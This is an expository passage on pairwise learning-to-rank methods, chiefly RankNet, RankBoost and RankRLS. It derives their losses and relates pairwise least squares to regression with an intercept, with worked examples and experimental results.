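With T = 1, this is the logistic loss that OpenAI later used in its work on summaries. A target of ½ can represent a tie, since the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. In a test on artificial data, though, training on ties made almost no difference.

The gradient for one comparison with T = 1 is

−(1 − P) × (gradient of f(i) − gradient of f(j)).

To compute the gradient, the program runs the network on i and stores the result, runs the same network on j, and then works backwards through both runs. A gradient descent step changes the weights to widen the gap between the scores of i and j. The factor 1 − P is the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so the weights change a lot after a confident mistake and very little when the pair is already well separated.

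If the network is a weighted sum, the gradient of f(i) is the list of features x(i). The weights (1, 3) put the earlier items, with features (3, 1) and (1, 2), in the wrong order. The gap is −1, so P is 0.27 and 1 − P is 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the program adds 0.5 × 0.73 × (2, −1) to the weights, which become (1.73, 2.63). The gap is now 0.83, so the order is right.

Burges and colleagues tested RankNet on 17,004 queries, each with up to 1,000 documents. Human judges had rated some of the documents from 1 to 5. The researchers measured *NDCG* over the first 15 results rather than pair accuracy. NDCG gives credit for highly rated documents near the top of the list and equals 1 for the best possible order.

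The methods competing with RankNet all train on one document at a time. PRank learns a score and the thresholds that divide it into grades. OAP-BPM averages many PRank models. RankProp fits scores to target values by least squares, adjusts the targets to fit the current ranking, and repeats.

| Method | NDCG on test queries | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank, quadratic | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |
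| PRank, linear | 0.412 | 11 min |
| OAP-BPM | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 | 23 min |
| RankNet, one layer | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |

The margins of error are about ±0.01. The fairest comparison is between RankProp and one-layer RankNet, because both use a single-layer network, and their margins overlap. The two-layer network is clearly ahead of RankProp, but part of its lead may come from the extra layer. Burges and colleagues did not test Ranking SVM, RankBoost or ordinary regression on the ratings, so the results favour RankNet over the methods they tested but do not show how much of the gain came from using pairs.

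### The number of pairs

Training on pairs can take a lot of computation because the number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of items. The 384,314 documents in RankNet's training set would form about 74 billion pairs if each were paired with every other.

Burges and colleagues trained RankNet on 3,464,289 pairs, or about nine per document. The number is this low because two documents form a pair only if they belong to the same query and have different ratings. They found that the document features took up far more memory than the list of pairs. Click data also keeps the number of pairs down. Joachims points out that if users click on only a few links per query, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of queries.

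Grouping doesn't help when a single group is large, but the exponential loss allows a shortcut if the items fall into two classes. Its value for a pair is a product:

exp(−(f(i) − f(j))) = exp(−f(i)) × exp(f(j)).

The total over all pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant document is therefore the sum of exp(−f(i)) over the relevant documents multiplied by the sum of exp(f(j)) over the irrelevant documents. RankBoost uses this to keep one weight per document instead of one per pair. With 100 relevant and 900 irrelevant documents, it stores 1,000 weights instead of 90,000.

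RankBoost also saves time when it searches for rules, because it doesn't have to go through the pairs again for each rule. For each item, it adds up the weights of the comparisons the item wins and subtracts the weights of those it loses. It then evaluates a rule by adding these totals over the items to which the rule gives a 1. This works for any set of comparisons, not just those between two classes of items.

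The hinge loss does not split into a product, but sorting the items still speeds up the computation. If the comparisons come from given scores, the program only has to count, for each item i, the worse items that f scores above f(i) − 1 and the better items that f scores below f(i) + 1. It can get these counts from a search tree without listing the pairs. In 2011, Airola and his colleagues used such a tree to train a linear Ranking SVM in time that grows as m log m. By then they had also found faster methods for a squared loss on the gap.

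## 2007–2013: least squares on pairs

The hinge, exponential and logistic losses use only the direction of a comparison. If the comparisons come from star ratings, a five-star film beating a one-star film counts the same as a five-star film beating a four-star film. In 2007, two teams independently proposed a loss that also uses the size of the difference. For two items with given scores s(i) and s(j), it is

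((s(i) − s(j)) − (f(i) − f(j)))².

If the ratings are 5 and 2, the score gap should be 3. A gap of 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, and a gap of −1 gives 16. Fitting score gaps by least squares is called *pairwise regression*, and the *pair loss* below is the sum of these squared errors over all linked pairs.

In *Magnitude-Preserving Ranking Algorithms*, Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi (2007) wanted the size of the gaps between scores to be useful. A film service could end its list of recommendations where the predicted score drops sharply, and a search engine could respond to such a drop by searching another collection. They named their method MPRank.

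Pahikkala, Tsivtsivadze and colleagues (2007) had a more practical aim. In *Learning to Rank with Pairwise Regularized Least-Squares*, they sought a substitute for the disagreement error that could be minimised with as little computation as fitting an ordinary regression. They called their method RankRLS, where RLS stands for "regularised least squares". MPRank compares every item with every other, while RankRLS compares only items from the same group. With a single group, the two methods minimise the same loss. Both include pairs with equal scores, whose target gap is 0, although the disagreement error ignores such pairs.

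Cortes and colleagues tested MPRank by predicting each viewer's film ratings from the ratings of 300 other people. The mean squared error in the rating differences was about 2.0 for MPRank and between 12.9 and 21.4 for RankBoost. This is a weak test because RankBoost doesn't use the size of a difference and its scores are not in stars, so the figures don't show which method orders the films better.

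### The loss as a matrix

Write e(i) = s(i) − f(i) for the *residual*, the part of the given score that f misses. Rearranging the terms turns the loss for one pair into

(e(i) − e(j))² = e(i)² + e(j)² − 2e(i)e(j).

A matrix L can collect these terms for all pairs. Start with zeros everywhere. For each linked pair, add 1 to the diagonal entries L(i, i) and L(j, j), and subtract 1 from L(i, j) and L(j, i). With three items and links 1–2 and 2–3, the rows of L are

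(1, −1, 0)
(−1, 2, −1)
(0, −1, 1).

If s, f and e stand for the columns of given scores, learned scores and residuals, the pair loss is

eᵀLe = (s − f)ᵀL(s − f).

L is the *graph Laplacian* of the preference graph. Each diagonal entry is the number of links one item has, and each row adds up to zero, so adding a constant to all the learned scores leaves the loss unchanged. L does not record the direction of the arrows. *Semi-supervised Ranking Pursuit* (Tsivtsivadze and Heskes, 2013) uses the same form with a weight for every pair, and these weights replace the 1s in L.

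With a kernel matrix K and coefficients a, the learned scores are Ka, so RankRLS minimises

(s − Ka)ᵀL(s − Ka) + λaᵀKa.

The gradient with respect to a is

−2KL(s − Ka) + 2λKa.

Setting this to zero and dividing by 2 gives K((LK + λI)a − Ls) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. If K is invertible, which Pahikkala and colleagues assume, the expression in brackets must be zero, so

(LK + λI)a = Ls.

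This is a set of m linear equations in m unknowns, one for each training item. A computer can solve them directly, without gradient descent. Replacing L with I gives a system of the same size, (K + λI)a = s, which is ordinary kernel regression on the scores.

### Why the number of pairs matters so little

Treating each pair as a training example quickly becomes impractical. With 2,500 items, there are 3,123,750 possible pairs, and a table of the similarities between all those pairs would have almost 10 trillion entries. By contrast, the matrices K and L have 6.25 million entries each, regardless of how many pairs are linked.

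The program uses the pairs only to build L, which takes four additions per pair. Solving the equations takes time that grows as m³, so the total time grows as m³ + l, where l is the number of pairs. If each pair appears at most once, l is less than m²/2, so the m³ term dominates.

If the comparisons come from scores, the program doesn't have to list the pairs. When it multiplies L by a column v, the entry for item i in a group of n items is n × v(i) minus the sum of v over the group. The program can compute each group's sum once and use it for every item in that group, so the work grows with the number of items.

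Pahikkala and colleagues timed RankRLS against a standard Ranking SVM program on Reuters news articles, using a Gaussian kernel.

| Articles | RankRLS | Ranking SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 s | 150 s |
| 1,000 | 10 s | 1,740 s |
| 2,500 | 83 s | 20,055 s |
| 6,000 | 841 s | no result |

At 2,500 articles, RankRLS took less than a minute and a half and Ranking SVM more than five and a half hours. Most of this difference comes from the SVM program used, which works on the pairs, rather than from the hinge loss. In the same paper, Pahikkala and colleagues also factored K as ZZᵀ and trained a fast linear Ranking SVM using the rows of Z as ordinary features. A single training run then took about as long as RankRLS.

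RankRLS has a clearer advantage when a researcher has to train many times, as is usual, because nobody knows the best λ in advance. It can compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of LK once, in time that grows as m³. Each further value of λ takes time that grows only as m², because changing λ adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. A Ranking SVM has to start training again for each value.

A similar shortcut speeds up testing on small data sets. *Leave-pair-out cross-validation* removes two items from the training data, trains on the rest, checks whether f orders the two correctly, and repeats this for every pair. With 100 items, this requires training 4,950 times. Cortes and colleagues had found a fast approximation. Pahikkala and colleagues found a way to compute the exact results for all pairs in time that grows as m², after one matrix inversion.

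The m³ term still makes the direct solution impractical for very large data sets. If the items have few features, the program can solve for the feature weights instead, and the time grows only linearly with the number of items. If there are many features but most are zero for any one item, as with words in documents, the program can improve an approximate solution step by step. Pahikkala and colleagues used this approach to train on more than 12,000 articles, with over 23 million comparisons, in a few seconds. For nonlinear kernels, they restrict the sum in f(x) to a small subset of the training items. Tsivtsivadze and Heskes add kernel functions one at a time, choosing whichever reduces the pair loss most, which also makes the function faster to evaluate.

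Because each item appears in many pairs, millions of pairs are not millions of independent observations. Cortes and colleagues proved a bound on how much the average loss on new pairs can exceed the average loss on the training pairs. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of items, not the number of pairs, and it is very loose. With ratings from 1 to 5, prediction errors of at most 4, a kernel that never exceeds 1, a weight of 1 on the average loss, and 10,000 items, the loss on new pairs can be about 30 higher under the bound, at 95% confidence. Giving every item the same score results in a loss of at most 16 on any pair.

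### Regression with a free intercept

Suppose the loss covers every pair in a group of n items. Adding up (e(i) − e(j))² over all i and j counts each pair twice and gives

2n Σ e(i)² − 2(Σ e(i))².

Half of this is the pair loss. If ē is the mean residual, then Σ e(i) = nē, and the pair loss becomes

n Σ e(i)² − n²ē² = n Σ (e(i) − ē)².

So the pair loss is n times the sum of squared residuals around their mean. The mean is also the constant b that makes Σ (e(i) − b)² as small as possible. Minimising the pair loss therefore gives the same function f as minimising

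Σ (s(i) − f(i) − b)²

over both f and b. This is pointwise regression with an *intercept* b, a constant added to every prediction. The intercept is free in the sense that the penalty on complexity doesn't apply to it. A penalty weight of λ in the pairwise problem corresponds to λ/n in the pointwise one, because the pair loss has the extra factor n. The intercept is the same for all items, so it has no effect on their order.

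Leaving out the intercept in pointwise regression can reverse the order of the items. Suppose three items have a single feature x, equal to 1, 2 and 3, and target scores of 12, 11 and 10. With f(x) = wx, pointwise regression gives w = 64/14, or about 4.57. The predictions are 4.57, 9.14 and 13.71, so every pair is in the wrong order. With an intercept b, it fits the scores exactly, with w = −1 and b = 13. Pairwise regression also gives w = −1. It has no intercept, so its scores are −1, −2 and −3, which are in the right order.

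Cortes and colleagues came close to this result. They rewrote the pair loss as a single sum over items by subtracting the average features and the average score. But they describe the solution as only "close to" kernel ridge regression, which is regression with the penalty λ‖f‖², and say that additional terms make it distinct. Those terms come from subtracting the averages, which has the same effect as including an unpenalized intercept. MPRank is therefore the same as ridge regression with an unpenalized intercept, though it differs from ridge regression without an intercept.

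An experiment on a single group therefore cannot show that squared loss works better on pairs than on points if the pointwise method has a free intercept and both methods can choose from equivalent values of λ. If the pointwise method has no free intercept, that alone may explain any difference. Consistent with this, the Turku developers say in *Learning to rank* that ordinary regression is often competitive when all items belong to one ranking. They recommend RankRLS when the data have groups or consist only of comparisons.

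With several groups, the pair loss is the sum of

n Σ (e(i) − ē)²

over the groups, where n and ē now belong to each group separately. Every group gets its own free intercept, and this can matter a great deal. Consider two search queries with two documents each, described by one feature x:

| Query | x | Given score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 |

Within each query, the score rises by 1 when x rises by 1. Pairwise regression compares documents only within a query, so it gives w = 1 and fits both score gaps exactly. Pointwise regression with one shared intercept gives w = −1, because the query with the higher values of x has the lower scores. This weight puts the documents in both queries in the wrong order.

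A pointwise method can also solve this problem if it has a separate intercept for each query. Those intercepts don't help predict scores for a new query, whose intercept is unknown, but sorting its documents doesn't require one.

The only remaining difference is the factor n. A document in a group of 100 has ten times the weight of a document in a group of 10, since it belongs to about ten times as many pairs. Dividing each group's loss by n gives every document the same weight and makes the method identical to pointwise regression with separate intercepts. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every group roughly the same weight. Pahikkala and colleagues suggest this for ranking the possible grammatical analyses of a sentence, because some sentences have many more analyses than others but all sentences are equally important.

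### Comparisons without scores

If people only say which item is better, RankRLS gives every comparison the same target and minimises

Σ (1 − (f(i) − f(j)))²,

where i is the preferred item. The choice of 1 is arbitrary. Without a penalty, a target of 2 would simply double all the scores.

Suppose several judges compare items i and j, and a share p of them prefers i. For this pair alone, the score gap that minimizes the squared loss is 2p − 1. It is 0.8 if nine of ten judges prefer i and 0.2 if six of ten do. The gap therefore reflects the size of the majority, which has little effect on the best gap for the hinge loss. It also stays finite when the judges are unanimous, unlike the best gap for the logistic loss.

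For k comparisons, expanding the squares gives

k − 2 Σ d(i)f(i) + fᵀLf,

where d(i) is the number of comparisons item i won minus the number it lost. The fit uses nothing else from the data. It depends on each item's wins minus losses and on which pairs people compared, but not otherwise on who beat whom. In the kernel version, d simply takes the place of Ls:

(LK + λI)a = d.

A circle of preferences therefore adds nothing to d. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each item has one win and one loss. Reversing all three results gives the same d and the same L, so the method cannot distinguish the two circles and gives the three items equal scores in both cases.

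The equations are easiest to interpret if every item has its own score and there is no penalty. They become Lf = d, and the row for item i says that

f(i) = average score of its opponents + d(i) / number of its comparisons.

So an item gets more credit for the same record against stronger opponents. The graph with five items and eight arrows that Dekel and colleagues used shows the effect. The method gives the following scores if they must add up to zero:

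| Item | Wins minus losses | Comparisons | Least-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |

Item 1 has the best record, but one of its wins was against item 4, which lost both its comparisons. Item 3 was never compared with item 4, and its least-squares score is slightly higher than item 1's. Sorting by the least-squares scores gives 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, which contradicts one arrow, the fewest possible for this graph. Sorting by wins minus losses gives 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which contradicts two. Least squares found the best order here partly by luck, because it minimises squared errors and isn't guaranteed to find the order with the fewest contradictions.

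If people compare every pair exactly once, the opponents' strength no longer affects the order. The equations then give f(i) = d(i)/n, so sorting by score is the same as sorting by number of wins.

RankRLS adds features to this scheme, so it can also score items that nobody has compared. An example in the Turku tutorial ranks Boston neighbourhoods by house price. Training on the prices of 250 neighbourhoods gives a pair accuracy of 0.857 on new ones. Training on 1,000 random comparisons among the same 250, with every gap fitted to 1, gives 0.862, even though these comparisons omit the size of the price differences and cover only about 3% of the 31,125 possible pairs. However, the comparisons came from the prices, so they never contradicted one another, whereas human judgements would.

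### Psychology and football

Least squares on pairs is much older than RankRLS. In "Case V", the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the perceived quality of each item varies independently and by the same amount. If 69% of judges prefer A to B, the normal curve puts A about 0.5 units above B. If 84% prefer B to C, B is about 1 unit above C. Comparing A with C gives a third distance, which will rarely be exactly 1.5.

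*Remarks on the method of paired comparisons* (Mosteller, 1951) showed that the usual way of combining such distances was already a least-squares solution. When judges have compared every pair, the solution places each item at its average distance from all the items, counting its distance from itself as zero. Mosteller also showed that the variations in perceived quality can be correlated, as long as the correlation is the same for every pair of items.

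Fitting every gap to 1 leads to a calculation similar to Mosteller's. If every pair has the same number of judges, it amounts to fitting each gap to 2p − 1, whereas Mosteller fits it to the distance from the normal curve. Unanimous pairs are a problem for Mosteller's version because a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite distance. In *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data*, Gulliksen (1955) found a solution that still works when many judgements are unanimous and doesn't need every pair to be compared, which made larger experiments practical.

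In sports, the margin of victory directly gives a distance between two teams. Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010), in *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs*, credit Leake with using the method to rank football teams in 1976. Suppose team A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 8. No scores fit all three results, because 3 + 2 is not 8. Least squares gives gaps of 4, 3 and 7, which are consistent and differ from each result by one point.

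Hirani and colleagues treat the part of the data that scores cannot fit as a measure of inconsistency. They describe HodgeRank, a method by Jiang and colleagues that splits this remainder into a local and a global part by solving a second least-squares problem. The local part comes from triangles of items that all met one another, as A, B and C did, and the global part comes from longer loops. If team 1 beats team 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, all by one point, and the other two pairs never play, there are no triangles, so all of the inconsistency is global.

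When every target is 1, a remainder doesn't always mean that the comparisons conflict. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the results fit the order A, B, C perfectly. But the score gaps cannot all be 1, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two. The best fit has gaps of 2/3 between A and B, 2/3 between B and C, and 4/3 between A and C, with a loss of 1/3.

Hirani and colleagues contrast least squares with the NP-hard search for the Kemeny order. Least squares only requires solving linear equations and also shows how far apart the items are.

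### Correct pairs with gaps that are too wide

A squared loss penalises a gap for being too wide as well as for being too narrow. The disagreement error doesn't, and this is the main objection to least squares on pairs. Suppose four items have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4:

| Learned scores | Mean squared error | Pair loss | Disagreement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25 | 20 | 0.5 |
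| 2.6, 2.5, 2.4, 2.3 | 1.515 | 24.2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 9 | 108 | 0 |

The first row only shifts the true scores by 10, so its pair loss is zero.

In the last row, the order is perfect and three of the four scores are exactly right, yet the pair loss is 108. The residuals are 0, 0, 0 and −6, with a mean of −1.5. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 27, and multiplying by 4 gives the pair loss. The third row has every pair backwards, but its pair loss is only 24.2 because its scores are so close together that no gap is far from its target. A perfect order can therefore have more than four times the pair loss of a reversed one. The hinge loss avoids this problem here, since it is zero for the last row and 7 for the reversed order.

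A comparison of fixed scores is a little unfair to the method, since training would choose neither of those rows if it could choose the true scores. The trouble starts when the form of f rules out a good fit. Suppose f is a weighted sum of two features, and the feature differences between the preferred and the other item in four comparisons are

(10, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (2, −1).

Weights of (1, 1) give gaps of 10, 1, 1 and 1, so all four comparisons are in the right order. But if every target is 1, the gap of 10 adds 81 to the loss. Least squares without a penalty instead gives weights of about (0.12, 0.42), which narrow that gap even though it was already on the right side. The gaps become 1.23, 0.42, 0.42 and −0.17, so the total loss falls to 2.1, but the last comparison is now in the wrong order.

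Near-ties cause the opposite problem when the targets come from scores. If two items have scores of 3.0 and 2.9 and the learned gap is −0.1, the order is wrong but the loss is only 0.04. The pair loss is therefore not an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs. Pahikkala and colleagues also propose dividing each pair's loss by (s(i) − s(j))², leaving out ties. Every misordered pair then has a loss of at least 1, and pairs with a large true difference have more room for error. The objection still holds, though. In the four-item example, the perfect order with the 10 now has a loss of 49, and the reversed order has a loss of 7.26.

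Cortes and colleagues also define a loss that is zero for a correctly ordered pair and the usual squared loss for a misordered one. This loss is not convex, although they say it is. When the true difference is 3, the loss is about 9 for a predicted difference just below zero and drops to 0 when the predicted difference reaches zero. Jumps like this also make the disagreement error hard to minimise. Cortes and colleagues didn't include this loss in their experiments.

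Pahikkala and colleagues concede that the hinge loss is arguably a better approximation of the disagreement error than the squared loss. They defend least squares by pointing to classification, where the squared loss has the same weakness. A least-squares classifier learns to output 1 for relevant documents and −1 for irrelevant ones, so an output of 5 for a relevant document incurs a large loss even though its sign is correct. Several studies had nevertheless found such classifiers about as accurate as support vector machines.

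They then checked whether the same was true of ranking by comparing RankRLS with Ranking SVM on ranking grammatical analyses, retrieving documents, classifying news articles and recommending items based on other people's ratings. The results were very similar, with no statistically significant differences. In the 2007 paper, RankRLS also performed comparably to Ranking SVM and RankBoost on a collection of search data.

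These results are a reasonable answer for the kinds of data tested. They don't prove that the two losses are equally good, since a small difference may fail to reach significance. All the RankRLS experiments also used a complexity penalty, which discourages very large gaps under either loss. Examples like the one with four comparisons depend on a few pairs whose features differ far more than the others do. A data set with many such pairs would be a harder test of the reply.

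## 2007–2013: training on pairs compared with predicting each score

When a data set contains scores, a program can either predict them or train on the differences between them. The early experiments with RankBoost and RankNet did not settle which works better for ranking, because the pointwise methods they were compared with were weak or differed in other ways. RankRLS allows a cleaner test because its pointwise counterpart, ordinary regularised least squares (RLS), uses the same kernels, penalty and squared error, but applies the error to single items instead of to pairs.

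The two methods also differ in that standard RLS has no free intercept. Within a single group, pairwise regression is the same as pointwise regression with a free intercept, so if RankRLS beats RLS there, the cause must be the missing intercept or the choice of λ. With several groups, RankRLS has a further advantage because every group gets its own intercept.

### Parses, documents, news and jokes

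The broadest comparison is in the 2009 paper on RankRLS that Airola reprints. It compares RankRLS with two baselines, RLS and Ranking SVM, on four kinds of task.

The first task was to rank a sentence's possible grammatical analyses, or parses, by how closely they match one made by hand. The researchers trained on 500 sentences from biomedical texts and tested on 600 others.

| Method | Disagreement error |
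|---|---|
| RLS | 0.252 |
| RankRLS, all pairs | 0.247 |
| RankRLS, pairs from the same sentence | 0.222 |
| Ranking SVM, pairs from the same sentence | 0.214 |

Training on all pairs, including parses of different sentences (second row), treats the whole data set as one group, so it amounts to pointwise regression with one free intercept. That lowers the error by only 0.005. Restricting the pairs to parses of the same sentence lowers it by another 0.025, so most of the gain comes from ignoring differences between sentences. Fitting every score difference to 1 gave an error of 0.225, so the size of the differences hardly mattered.

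The second task was document retrieval, on three collections of search queries with graded documents.

| Method | Ohsumed | TREC 2003 | TREC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLS | 0.346 | 0.153 | 0.044 |
| RankRLS, all pairs | 0.346 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| RankRLS, pairs from the same query | 0.340 | 0.145 | 0.034 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.336 | 0.150 | 0.041 |
| RankBoost | 0.351 | 0.138 | 0.034 |

Here RLS is close behind the ranking methods. Leaving out pairs from different queries made a statistically significant difference only on TREC 2004. This may be because the researchers had rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 within each query. In the earlier example where pointwise regression put the documents of two queries in the wrong order, rescaling would make the feature values 0 and 1 in both queries. Pointwise regression with a shared intercept would then find the correct weight of 1.

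For the third task, the programs learned from 500 Reuters articles to recognise each of 25 topics, then ranked 12,397 other articles for each topic. RankRLS had the higher AUC on all 25 topics, with an average of 0.947 against 0.880 for RLS. The difference was tiny for common topics and huge for some of the rare ones:

| Topic | Training articles on the topic | RLS | RankRLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings | 158 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
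| Acquisitions | 94 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Corn | 11 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| Consumer prices | 3 | 0.601 | 0.947 |
| Reserves | 2 | 0.511 | 0.943 |

Airola explains that pointwise methods can produce poor rankings when the data is imbalanced. If only 2 articles in 500 are relevant, a function that gives every article the average label has a small squared error but doesn't rank any article above another.

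The missing intercept can make this worse. For example, let relevant documents have the label 1 and irrelevant ones −1, with a single feature x that is 2 for the one relevant document and 1 for all the others. With f(x) = wx and one irrelevant document, least squares gives w = 0.2, which ranks the documents correctly. With two irrelevant documents, w is 0 and all the documents tie. With four, w is −0.25 and the relevant document comes last. Adding an intercept gives the correct ranking in all three cases, with w = 2 and b = −3. Labels of 1 and 0 would also keep w positive here, even without an intercept, so the ranking depends on the label coding too.

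Because each Reuters topic is a single ranking, RankRLS trained on all pairs, including ties, is the same as regression with a free intercept. The researchers found that including the tied pairs made almost no difference. The Reuters results are therefore good evidence against leaving out the intercept when relevant items are rare, but they don't show that training on pairs is better than predicting each score.

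The fourth task used Jester, a collection of ratings from −10 to 10 for 100 jokes. For each of 300 users, each method learned from half of the jokes the user had rated, then ranked the other half. The features of a joke were its ratings from 300 other people. When those people had rated 20–40 jokes each, the disagreement error was 0.414 for RLS and 0.413 for both RankRLS and Ranking SVM. When the researchers chose the other people at random, all three methods had an error of 0.371.

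The version of RankRLS that divides each pair's loss by the squared difference of the scores did worse on the jokes, with an error of 0.445 in the 20–40 group, although it was the best version on the parses (0.216). Near-ties may be the cause, since Jester ratings are real numbers and this version multiplies a pair's loss by 100 when the two ratings differ by only 0.1.

### Jester again, and MovieLens

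Tsivtsivadze and Heskes repeated the Jester experiment with almost the same design, but averaged the results over ten different samples of 300 test users. They then did the same with MovieLens, which has about a million film ratings from 1 to 5. The column headings give the number of items rated by each person whose ratings served as features, and the figures are disagreement errors.

| Method | Jester 20–40 | Jester 40–60 | Jester 60–80 | MovieLens 20–40 | MovieLens 40–60 | MovieLens 60–80 |
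|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLS | 0.425 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.482 |
| RankRLS | 0.409 | 0.407 | 0.374 | 0.479 | 0.472 | 0.455 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.412 | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.481 | 0.472 | 0.453 |

This time the ranking methods did better than regression, and on Jester the difference was statistically significant but small. A user with 50 ratings has 25 jokes in the test half, which form 300 pairs. Lowering the error from 0.425 to 0.409 puts about five more of those pairs in the right order.

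Tsivtsivadze and Heskes also trained the methods on half of each user's training ratings. With half the ratings, RankRLS had errors of 0.429, 0.418 and 0.393 in the three Jester groups, while RLS with all the ratings had errors of 0.425, 0.419 and 0.383. In the first two groups, switching to pairs helped about as much as doubling the number of ratings from each user. In the third group, it helped less than doubling did.

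It is harder to say why pairs helped here but not in the 2009 paper. In the 20–40 group, RankRLS had similar errors in the two papers (0.413 and 0.409), but RLS's error rose from 0.414 to 0.425. Each user's jokes form a single group, so the squared loss on pairs has no advantage over regression with a free intercept and an equivalent λ. The later result probably reflects how the researchers set up or tuned the regression.

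The MovieLens results fit this explanation. All the ratings are positive, so a function without an intercept has to use its features to reach the average rating before it can separate the films. RLS was barely better than random guessing. But RankRLS was not much better either, so these features are apparently weak predictors of which films a user prefers.

### Keeping the level of the scores

Training on pairs makes the scores less accurate as predictions, because it leaves their overall level undetermined. In the 20–40 group of Jester, the mean squared error was 21.6 for RLS and 33.8 for RankRLS, which correspond to typical errors of about 4.6 and 5.8 points on a 20-point scale.

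For a single group, the program can restore the free intercept after training by computing the average residual, s(i) − f(i), over the training items and adding it to every score. This doesn't change the order.

Tsivtsivadze and Heskes change the loss instead. They replace the graph Laplacian L with

βI + (1 − β)L,

where β is between 0 and 1. In terms of the residuals e(i), the loss becomes

β Σ e(i)² + (1 − β) × pair loss.

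Setting β to 1 gives pointwise regression and setting it to 0 gives pairwise regression. They tested the mixture with their own algorithm. The results for the 20–40 group were:

| β | Disagreement error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (points only) | 0.428 | 20.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.413 | 23.2 |
| 0 (pairs only) | 0.410 | 34.0 |

The mixture is not the best at either ranking or predicting scores, but it achieves about five-sixths of the improvement in ranking, and its squared error is much closer to the pointwise method's than to the pairwise method's.

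A little algebra shows why the compromise is so cheap. Let ē be the average residual in a single group of n items. The sum of squared residuals is Σ (e(i) − ē)² + nē², and the pair loss is n Σ (e(i) − ē)², so the mixed loss is

(β + (1 − β)n) Σ (e(i) − ē)² + βnē².

The first term measures errors in the differences between items, and the second measures the error in their level. For n = 25 and β = 0.5, the two coefficients are 13 and 12.5, compared with 1 and 25 in pointwise regression. The mixture therefore reduces the relative weight of the level by a factor of 26 but doesn't remove it. An equal mixture is much closer to ranking than it sounds because the pair loss has many more terms.

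For a single group, the mixture is also the same as pointwise regression with a penalised intercept. Suppose the program minimises

Σ (e(i) − b)² + μb²

over b as well as f. The best b is nē/(n + μ), and substituting it leaves Σ (e(i) − ē)² + (nμ/(n + μ))ē². With μ = β/(1 − β), this is the mixed loss divided by a constant. A β of 0.5 gives μ = 1. So the mixture lies between having no intercept, where μ is infinite, and having a free one, where μ is 0.

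Sculley had proposed a combined loss in 2010. As Tsivtsivadze and Heskes describe it, his method adds a weighted regression loss to a weighted ranking loss and minimises the sum by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the function using a small sample of the data at a time. He argued that training for both goals prevents functions that do well on one measure and badly on another. It could even improve regression when one class is much rarer than the other. In his experiments, the combined method predicted values about as well as regression and ranked about as well as a ranking method. Tsivtsivadze and Heskes consider their own version simpler because it needs only one matrix.

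### An argument from generalisation bounds

These experiments cover particular data sets. *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2012) gives a more general argument for the ranking loss. It studies *conditional ranking*, where the order depends on a given object. For example, a game site might rank possible opponents by how hard they are for a particular player to beat, so each player has a separate group of opponents.

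The argument begins by subtracting the group's average from every given score. Let C be the matrix that performs this subtraction. (For groups whose items are all compared, it is the graph Laplacian with each group's block divided by the group's size.) Subtracting the average a second time has no effect, so CC = C, and the centred scores satisfy Cs = s. The solution of RankRLS can then be rewritten as

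(CK + λI)⁻¹Cs = (CKC + λI)⁻¹s.

The right-hand side is the solution of pointwise regression with CKC in place of the kernel matrix K. RankRLS is therefore ordinary regression with a kernel that allows only functions whose values average to zero within each group. These functions can fit the centred scores as well as the larger class allowed by the original kernel, because the centred scores also average to zero within each group.

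Pahikkala and colleagues then use a known type of bound for regularised least squares. With a probability of at least 1 − η,

error of the learned function − error of the best function in the class ≤ B.

The best functions in the two classes have the same error, so only B differs. In one version of the bound, B is proportional to κ, the largest value of k(x, x) over all items x. Pahikkala and colleagues say that κ is lower for the centred kernel, which makes the bound tighter, and conclude that RankRLS is likely to generalise better.

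They give no proof that κ is lower, and it isn't always true. For example, suppose a group of four items has a single feature with values 1, 1, 1 and −1, and k is the product of two items' feature values. Every k(x, x) is 1. The mean feature is 0.5, so centring changes the values to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and the largest k(x, x) rises to 2.25. Centring never raises the average of k(x, x) over a group, and here it lowers it from 1 to 0.75, but the bound depends on the largest value.

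Even where κ is lower, a tighter upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error is smaller. The bound also applies to the squared error in predicting score differences, and Pahikkala and colleagues say that extending the analysis to the number of misordered pairs is an open problem.

The comparison with RankRLS in this argument also uses a pointwise method whose scores are already centred, and centring may be most of what a pointwise method needs. In the two-query example, subtracting each query's average score before pointwise regression changes the weight from −1 to 0.2. The correct weight is 1, so the predicted score gaps are too small, but the order within each query is right.

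### Evidence for predicting the scores

Pointwise regression did well in a large competition in 2010. Yahoo released two data sets that it had used to train its own search engine (Chapelle and Chang, 2011, *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*). The contest attracted 1,055 teams, according to Communications of the ACM. The teams received each document's features and a relevance grade from 0 to 4, and had to rank the documents for new queries.

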